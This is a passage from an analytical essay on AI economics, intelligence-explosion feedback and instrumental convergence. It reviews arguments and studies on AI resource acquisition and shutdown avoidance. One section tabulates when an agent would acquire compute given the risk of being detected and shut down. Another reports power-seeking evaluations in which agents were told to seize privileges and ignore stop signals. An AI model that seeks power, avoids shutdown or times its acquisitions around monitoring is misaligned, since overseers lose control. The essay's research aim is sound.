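The second firm can sell any amount at the same price, but in most markets extra output pushes the price down. The effect on total resource use then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If efficiency gains lower the price in proportion, total resource use falls when the elasticity is below one and rises when it is above one. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect. When it outweighs the original saving, they call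 it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in 1865.

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, customers would use about 2.2 times as much and spend 55 percent less, but if it were 1.1, they would use about 5.9 times as much and spend 17 percent more. If the whole price cut came from using less computing per token, total computing would change by the same percentages as spending.

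The best estimate so far comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, they used data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and found short-run elasticities just above the dividing line of one. They concluded that there was limited scope for the Jevons paradox. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, but found that people used some very cheap models for so many more tasks that total token use rose.

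Customers may respond more to lower prices once they have had time to build products around a cheaper model. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that this happened after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the usual running cost. In its account, jobs such as bulk document processing became worth doing, and demand grew rapidly. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how much demand would have grown anyway.

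People can also use more tokens for each request. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell. If the energy needed per token had halved over those months, a request in October would still have used about 44 percent more energy than one in March. The study couldn't determine whether lower prices caused the increase. Its estimates of the price effect changed sign depending on the statistical method, partly because people give their most complex work to the most capable models.

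### Prices and spending in 2025 and 2026

The price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly, by roughly a thousandfold according to Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's 2026 follow-up to their study. The rate has varied by class of model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Flagship models showed no clear decline, because companies charged far more for models that reason at length before answering.

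Many customers have used the savings to buy better models. According to a summary of research by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat while the price per unit of intelligence fell. A customer who moves to a better model each year at the same price per token gets more for the money but spends no less.

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and would reach as much as $740 billion in 2026 under the companies' plans. The 2026 total is the sum of figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026): about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. TNW reported in October that these companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending,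 including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Capital spending is a poor measure of how much AI people are using now, because a data centre built this year may run for decades and its owner may have misjudged demand. Still, Tunguz cites Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two thirds each year, while the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold. Developers have used both the extra efficiency and the extra chips to train better models, rather than using less computing to train models of the same ability.

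Resource use has not fallen so far as AI has become more efficient, but these trends don't prove that efficiency caused the growth in spending. New abilities, competition and investors' expectations could all have raised spending even if the cost per token had not fallen. A forecaster therefore can't reliably predict future demand by multiplying past growth in efficiency by a fixed rebound effect.

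### Two ways to count growth in intelligence

The choice of definition matters more in models of how AI could speed up its own progress. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) examines the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its abilities to improve AI.

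Yudkowsky illustrates the possibilities with a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first artificial chain reaction to sustain itself, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a nuclear weapon, k might be about 2.3. He describes three corresponding cases for AI:

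- In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, and progress stalls.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI does a growing share of the world economy's intellectual work, and growth speeds up gradually enough to give people some chance to react.
- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself quickly, by rewriting its software or by gaining access to far more hardware.

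Yudkowsky counts more computing power, faster computers and better algorithms as returns, which fits a goal-achievement definition of intelligence. If an AI rents ten times as many servers and can then solve harder problems, it has become more intelligent by that definition. By an efficiency definition, it has become more intelligent only if it gets more from each server, and with diminishing returns it would get less. Two forecasters using different definitions could therefore expect the same events but disagree about whether those events amount to an intelligence explosion.

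Cunningham and colleagues avoid this confusion by using separate quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Training compute, T, is the compute the developer uses to train the model. The model's capability, C, depends on A × T, so doubling either A or T has the same effect on C. A corresponds roughly to defining intelligence as efficiency, and C to defining it as achieving goals.

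Compute (C) can grow even if algorithmic efficiency (A) doesn't. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips, which make the next model more capable. If this loop were strong enough, capability would accelerate even without better algorithms, and someone tracking only efficiency would miss it.

### How strong is the feedback?

Most researchers are interested in the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and that research improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without extra people or chips.

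In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This suggests that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same rate. For progress to speed up by itself, a doubling of efficiency must make AI so much more useful that research effort more than doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Each point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent to sustain the acceleration.

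The estimate of the actual gain is based on two Claude models 16 points apart. The older one was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold increase in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. Doubling efficiency would therefore raise research effort by about 48 percent, roughly half of what is needed.

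Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If it is, the feedback was even weaker. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers, so the current figure may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

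### Could a shortage of compute slow AI research?

An AI that can do a researcher's thinking may still have to wait for experiments, which need chips. If extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments, the two inputs are what economists call substitutes, and AI research could speed up even with a fixed supply of chips. If each new idea needs its own large experiment, the inputs are complements, and millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

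Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can substitute for computing. One version of their production function implied that the two are strong substitutes, and the other that they are strong complements. With data from only four companies, the answer depends on which version is used.

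Better algorithms may also need more compute to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A to 20 changes nothing, but doubling T as well raises capability to 400. There is some evidence for a milder version of this effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

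This may be partly because developers with growing supplies of chips had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with few chips. If chips became scarce, they might look harder. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't treat the past pattern as proof that progress would stop without more compute.

Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A definition of efficiency has to count the gain from data either as an improvement in the system or as a better supply of one of its resources. The choice also affects forecasts, because a developer might run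 out of ways to filter web pages while still finding better algorithms.

Even with enough chips and data, easy improvements may run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest. This fits METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, where AI agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

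### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that at least one part of AI progress, pretraining, has sped up. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

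A developer can reduce loss by using more compute, better algorithms or better data. The speed at which loss fell is evidence of growing ability but not necessarily of growing efficiency, because we can't tell from it which of these OpenAI used. Cunningham and colleagues note that there is little public data on how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024.

The acceleration might also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute at once. This fits the shape of the curve, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. The same post reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact and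 that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small.

Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds Anthropic's own loss curve and makes the same point about what loss leaves out. A forecast based only on pretraining would omit the compute that developers use for reinforcement learning and that customers use to run the finished models.

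### Does computational complexity limit the value of more compute?

Some writers expect AI progress to fizzle because many problems become much harder as they get larger. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives an example in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a system only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself.

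Yudkowsky's fizzle case assumes a steeper version of this, in which the results of w units of work grow only with log(w). With logarithms to base 2, an AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gains about 9.97 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 9.98 instead of 9.97, and further rounds barely increase the result.

The essayist Gwern replies to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI could always copy itself, so it would never have to settle for a successor 70 percent as intelligent. More importantly, Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing. Even if each step up in intelligence needs more computing than the last, an AI can still take the next step as long as more computing is available.

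Gwern's other objections concern the move from mathematics to practical results:

- Most hardness results are about exact solutions in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, but researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. For 1.9 million cities, they have found a route within 0.05 percent of the best.
- Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two systems can face the same limit while one is a thousand times as fast.
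- A small advantage can have large effects. A chess program that wins 94 percent of its games against the world's best player would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.
- A developer can run many copies of an AI, which could change the economy even if no copy could solve larger problems than a person can.

These are good reasons not to infer a limit on AI's effects from the difficulty of a class of problems, but weaker reasons to predict rapid growth. Some hard problems have good approximate solutions, but designing better AI may not be one of them, and using more computing power helps only while someone can supply it. Gwern accepts that a more detailed analysis, linking computing power to performance and performance to consequences, could establish a limit.

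Gwern's essay warned that some proofs that problems are hard depend on unproved conjectures that could be false. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted one of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Many hardness results had assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version of it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the stronger version is also false, so those results lose their support.

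The problems haven't necessarily become easy. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is faster than exponential, but for n = 10,000 it would still need about 10^30 steps. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm remains open, because this is equivalent to whether P equals NP. Some hardness results never relied on the hypothesis. For example, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on ever larger boards requires exponential time, yet computers easily beat people at ordinary chess.

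Steeply rising costs also don't imply that developers will spend less as their algorithms improve. Suppose each doubling of A × T improves a model by the same amount, and a developer values each improvement at $1 million. Raising the training budget from $500,000 to $1 million is worthwhile because it adds $1 million of value for $500,000. Going from $1 million to $2 million only breaks even, and going any further loses money.

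If the developer's algorithms become twice as efficient, the model improves at every budget, but doubling the budget still costs the same and brings the same gain. The best budget therefore doesn't change. It rises only if the next improvement becomes more valuable, for instance because the model can now do a job that customers will pay for.

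## What each definition implies for instrumental convergence

People decide how much computing power most of today's AI systems get. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what advanced systems would do to get more for themselves. The argument for it has four steps:

1. More resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will notice this.
3. An agent that notices a better way to achieve its goal will use it.
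4. Therefore, sufficiently intelligent agents with almost any goal will try to acquire resources.

The word "intelligent" first appears in step 2, where it refers to the ability to notice useful means. Writers often leave out step 3 and assume that an intelligent agent acts on whatever it notices.

Steve Omohundro, whose papers made the argument for instrumental convergence well known, defined intelligence in terms of limited resources, even though we might expect highly intelligent agents to have less reason to acquire anything if intelligence means doing a lot with a little.

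### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. On the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he defines intelligence as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources", because unlimited computation would make many problems easy.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutoring, so it has a reason to acquire both. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It also has a reason to make its search algorithm more efficient, because a single improvement would help in every later game. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and expects a system to act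 on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

Saving resources and acquiring more both help the robot win, so the two drives have the same source. Suppose the robot has ten processors that each search a million positions a second. Either doubling the algorithm's efficiency or adding ten processors would let it search 20 million positions a second, and doing both would let it search 40 million. After the algorithm improves, each new processor adds twice as many positions as before. More processors would be useless only if searching more positions would not help the robot win more games.

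Including efficiency in the definition of intelligence therefore doesn't remove the drive to acquire resources, though including it in the agent's goal might. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an exception to this drive, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro similarly suggests that early systems should place a low value on using resources outside a fixed initial pool.

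He warns that narrower restrictions are easy to get around. If the chess robot were averse to being within 10 feet of a cash machine, it might stand just over 10 feet away and rob people there. If it were averse to taking things by force, it might hire someone else to do so.

### From simple machines to self-improving ones

The chess robot always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which no real machine can do. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, estimates that calculating that action directly takes about N × S^N × A^N steps, where S is the number of possible observations, A the number of possible actions and N the number of rounds. If all three are 10, that is 10^21 steps, or about 30,000 years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

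Omohundro therefore considers "rationally shaped" systems, which come as close to the fully rational action as their computing resources allow. This is much like bounded optimality. As the machine becomes more powerful, the best design for it changes. The Two Coins Game can illustrate the stages:

- A stimulus-response system reacts directly to what it observes. It might always guess one head when it sees the coins go up.
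- A simple learning system keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.
- A system with episodic memory recalls particular rounds, such as the ones in which a different person tossed the coins.
- A deliberating system builds a model of the game and compares plans before it acts.
- A meta-reasoning system also decides how much time to spend on deliberating.
- A self-improving system can redesign its own program.
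- A fully rational system always finds the best action.

Omohundro concludes that sufficiently powerful systems in this series have all the drives of a fully rational one. Weaker systems may be unable to act on these drives at first, but he expects them to gain resources and improve themselves until they can.

Omohundro's conclusion is doubtful for the simplest designs and more plausible for systems that can at least deliberate. A program that always guesses one head cannot represent a faster processor, let alone a plan to get one. The perfectly programmed calculator discussed earlier is bounded-optimal, but it will never try to acquire a second chip. Some simple machines, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger, do gather resources, but only because a designer built in that behaviour.

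Systems with limited resources have more reasons to acquire resources and improve themselves. In slides for his talk *Minds Making Minds* (2011), Omohundro states that every limited AI will want to improve itself, while fully rational systems have no need to. AIXI, for example, already has unlimited computation, so it could gain nothing by thinking on more processors. It might still collect money or machines if they led to more reward. A real agent could use extra resources both to think and to carry out its plans.

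Steunebrink and colleagues also combine saving resources with getting more of them. They pair each of three basic resources with an activity that obtains more of it: working for energy, playing for new information, and "dreaming" for time. A dreaming machine is disconnected from its surroundings and processes what it has recorded and speeds up its skills. Omohundro predicts that such drives will emerge from other goals, whereas Steunebrink and colleagues recommend that designers build them in. They also recommend that someone supervise the machine while it plays.

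### Bostrom's thesis and a formal model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. As Thorstad quotes it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and his definition doesn't mention resources. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, conclude that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want to take the resources that people depend on.

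In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this reasoning into theorems. Their model universe has separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's state. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and it can take some actions in a region only if it has put the necessary resources there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that produces new resources in a region and eventually replaces any it uses. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels later generate at least as much energy as it took to build them.

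Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that doesn't care what happens in a certain region. They prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from that region if the resources gained there, after accounting for those spent, would let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. This also holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

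Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a "Bit Universe". In a small version, regions A and B each contain four bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in A and is indifferent to B. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If all the bits in A start as 0s, an agent that leaves B alone can score at most 2, by burning two bits in A and flipping the other two. If it burns all four bits in B, it can flip every bit in A and score 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask us to imagine that people live in the region the agent is indifferent to.

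The proof assumes steps 2 and 3 of the argument, because the agent always carries out the best of all feasible strategies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that the result may have little bearing on which strategies a limited program would find. They also suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal extra incentives, such as an incentive to acquire computing power. The theorems cover only acquisitions that recover the resources spent on them, and a real-world agent has to find out which ones do.

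### When acquiring resources isn't worth it

Acquiring resources can take time, money and planning, and it can be risky. Suppose an agent gains 10 if it succeeds at a task, but loses 3 by first acquiring more computing power, whether or not it succeeds. If the extra power would raise its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95, the expected gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the loss. If it would raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected gain is 8, so the agent should acquire it. The agent breaks even if its chance of success rises by 0.3.

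An agent that uses its existing resources well is more likely to start with a 0.90 chance of success, and so have little to gain from acquiring more. In this case, greater efficiency weakens the incentive to acquire resources. But a capable agent may also be better at acquiring them. If the cost of acquiring them fell from 3 to 0.2, even the gain of 0.5 would be worthwhile.

The agent may also be able to use the same resources for many tasks. If extra computing power adds 0.5 to the expected value of each task, then by the seventh task the agent has gained more than it gave up to acquire that power. Omohundro similarly says that systems will prefer to acquire resources quickly because they can then use them for longer.

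The risk of being shut down can reverse this conclusion. The table shows the agent's expected results if there is a 10 percent chance that people will detect the acquisition and shut the agent down before it starts its tasks.

| Chance of success | Number of tasks | Without acquiring | Acquiring, no risk | Acquiring, 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | 1 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.55 |
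| Rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | 10 | 90 | 92 | 82.5 |
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 87 | 78 |

With ten tasks and a 0.90 chance of success at each, the agent should acquire the computing power only if the risk of shutdown is below about 2 percent. The agent that starts with a 0.1 chance has much less to lose, so it should acquire it even at a risk of 10 percent. Closer monitoring can therefore change what is worthwhile for some agents without changing their goals or abilities.

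Even looking for resources uses resources. Suppose the agent must use 1 unit on planning to find out whether a worthwhile acquisition exists, and has a 20 percent chance of finding one with a net gain of 4 units. The expected gain from searching is 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit used, so a resource-rational agent wouldn't search. It might then miss an acquisition that would have helped it, which is an exception to step 2 that isn't due to a lack of intelligence.

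### Predicting an agent's choices without knowing its goal

These calculations depend on what the agent wants and how likely it is to succeed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict if we don't know an agent's goal. Tarsney imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated preferences, with no outcome favoured in advance, and defines its power as the range of probabilities it can give to the various outcomes.

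Tarsney proves that if one position offers every option that another does and some more, the random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's options in this way, although Tarsney notes that supposing they help with every possible end takes quite a bit of idealisation.

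Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the expected utility for two agents that value good outcomes at 1 and bad ones at 0.

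| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three good outcomes, one bad) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome, three bad) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that rules out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a position that favours the good outcome. We can't predict which position a random agent will choose unless we know which kind of preferences is more common. Tarsney uses this to prove that no measure of power that ranks every pair of positions can reliably predict what such agents will choose.

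An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected-utility maximiser would find this attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or pursuing power had very serious downsides. But if future AI agents have many rivals and seeking power is dangerous, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

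To apply this result to a real system, we need to know the most it could achieve with any resources it might acquire. A score for results per dollar doesn't contain this information.

### The gap between useful and pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that people often combine. One is that certain things, such as power, would help many agents achieve their goals. Another is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

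This is an objection to step 3. The chess robot values only winning, so anything that helps it win is worth doing to it. An agent with several values may notice that a theft would serve one of them and still refuse. The example doesn't count against milder forms of convergence, since Thorstad also says he very much hopes to be paid every month.

He then examines an influential set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry different rewards, and a state has more power if the agent can reach more options from it. They prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so under most reward assignments it does better by avoiding shutdown.

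Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states, and can stay forever in whichever state has the highest reward. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two room states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent avoids it in the other four.

Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland in ten twelfths of the possible assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep forever. If this is right, we have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because an agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, we can't infer much from the number of states in the original model either.

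Thorstad also doubts that we can learn which values a trained system is likely to have by counting possible rewards. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could in principle have had values that favoured robbing her, but that doesn't mean they avoided those values by luck. Training might similarly make some values much more likely than others.

Thorstad offers GPT-4o as evidence that language models understand such values, reporting that it refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer more quickly. This shows that the model could recognise a bad plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task if nobody asked.

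Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and more about how much evidence we need before we worry than about how AI systems will behave. Thorstad thinks a claim as strong as permanent disempowerment needs a correspondingly strong argument, but doesn't claim to have proved that real AI systems will be safe. Tarsney doesn't claim that their goals will be random, but remarks that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

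### Do risk arguments use two senses of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the word "intelligence" is used in the usual argument for existential risk from AI. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second premise, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given goal.

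Müller and Cannon apply this objection to Omohundro's chess-playing machine. Existing programs play board games better than any human but have no information about the world beyond the board. A program would have to consider its situation outside the game to work out that it could win more games by taking over the electricity supply. They ask why a system that can do this would not also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing. They imagine a much-improved version of AlphaGo that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and see no reason why it couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

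Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought we can without necessarily agreeing with it. If it judges everything by the number of games it wins, it will conclude that nothing is more important than winning. It would also judge any proposed new goal by its current one, and adopting a different goal would usually lead to fewer wins.

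Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens a machine that wants to make paperclips. If the machine agrees to care about ecosystems instead, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find. The machine changes its goal, but only because this leads to more paperclips. Häggström also accepts that the possibility of objective moral truths leaves some questions about the argument unsettled.

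Müller and Cannon are right that great skill at one game doesn't give a system a view of the wider world. But they quote Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of instrumental intelligence, and that definition requires success in a wide range of environments. A program that can only play Go would score very low on it, as Deep Blue does. An agent with a high score would often have to look beyond its immediate task, but the definition doesn't require it to question its final goal. Neither paper's definitions can settle whether real systems with such broad abilities tend to question their goals.

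Adding a resource clause wouldn't help either side. An agent could reflect on its goals, or fail to, on any budget.

### Tests of AI agents

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a given goal. Most models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height from noisy measurements when that was their only task, but much worse when it was part of a larger task. Models often fell short when they had to gather information, which is a resource. An agent can therefore fail to acquire a useful resource even when it has the ability and its instructions don't forbid it.

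*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests for self-preservation and resource acquisition in agents that work through a command line. It runs each model 168 times and varies eight conditions, including whether anyone is monitoring the agent, what the agent is permitted to do, and whether it can finish the task honestly. It also varies how useful the unwanted behaviour would be, which matters for the convergence argument because an agent that takes extra resources for instrumental reasons should do so more often when they help.

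A sample of 168 runs is too small to rule out rare behaviour. Even if a model never misbehaved in those runs, its true misbehaviour rate could be as high as about 1.8 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

In *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in leading models, an AI judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82 percent of cases across all models and conditions. The categories included resource acquisition, self-preservation and concealment. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, they agreed with 40 of the flagged cases and considered 11 harmless. If the same proportion of all flagged cases were harmless, the true rate would be about 1.4 percent.

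To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and ignore signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can recognise blatant power-seeking, but an agent that sought power without being told to might be less obvious about it.

These results count against the idea that current agents seek power whenever they can, but they reveal less about why agents usually don't. An agent may leave extra resources alone because they wouldn't help enough, because it didn't notice them, or because training taught it to stay within its task. The first two explanations might no longer apply to a more capable agent with a harder task.

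Agents can also acquire too many resources for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. The agent that ran up the $6,531 Amazon bill apparently misjudged how much computing its task required, and a more efficient agent would have rented less.

### Which steps depend on the definition

A new definition of intelligence can't change step 1, because whether more processors would help an agent prove a theorem depends on the theorem, the agent and the processors. The definition does change which agents step 2 is about.

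Under a goal-achievement definition, a highly intelligent agent gets a lot of reward in many environments. Where acquiring resources brings more reward, the agent will usually have to notice this and act on it to keep its high score. Steps 2 and 3 then seem to follow from the definition, but this is because the formula fixes the goal. In an environment that rewarded only money, Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank would lower his score. We can't infer from a high score that an agent would have the same goal outside the test.

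Under a bounded definition, step 2 is false as a general claim, because the perfectly programmed calculator meets the definition but cannot notice anything. Under an efficiency definition, a system that uses few resources but can solve only one easy task may rank above one that can plan a bank robbery. Someone who accepts either definition can still repair the argument by replacing "sufficiently intelligent" with "able to find and carry out plans to acquire resources". The argument would then lead to the same prediction about the same systems, whether or not we call them intelligent.

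Step 3 depends on what the agent values and what it would have to give up to acquire the resources. A definition can influence an agent's values if developers turn it into a training target. For example, a developer who trained a system to maximise its ARC-AGI-3 score would reward it for making few moves in the games. The score doesn't count computation, so the system would still benefit from using as many processors as it could get.
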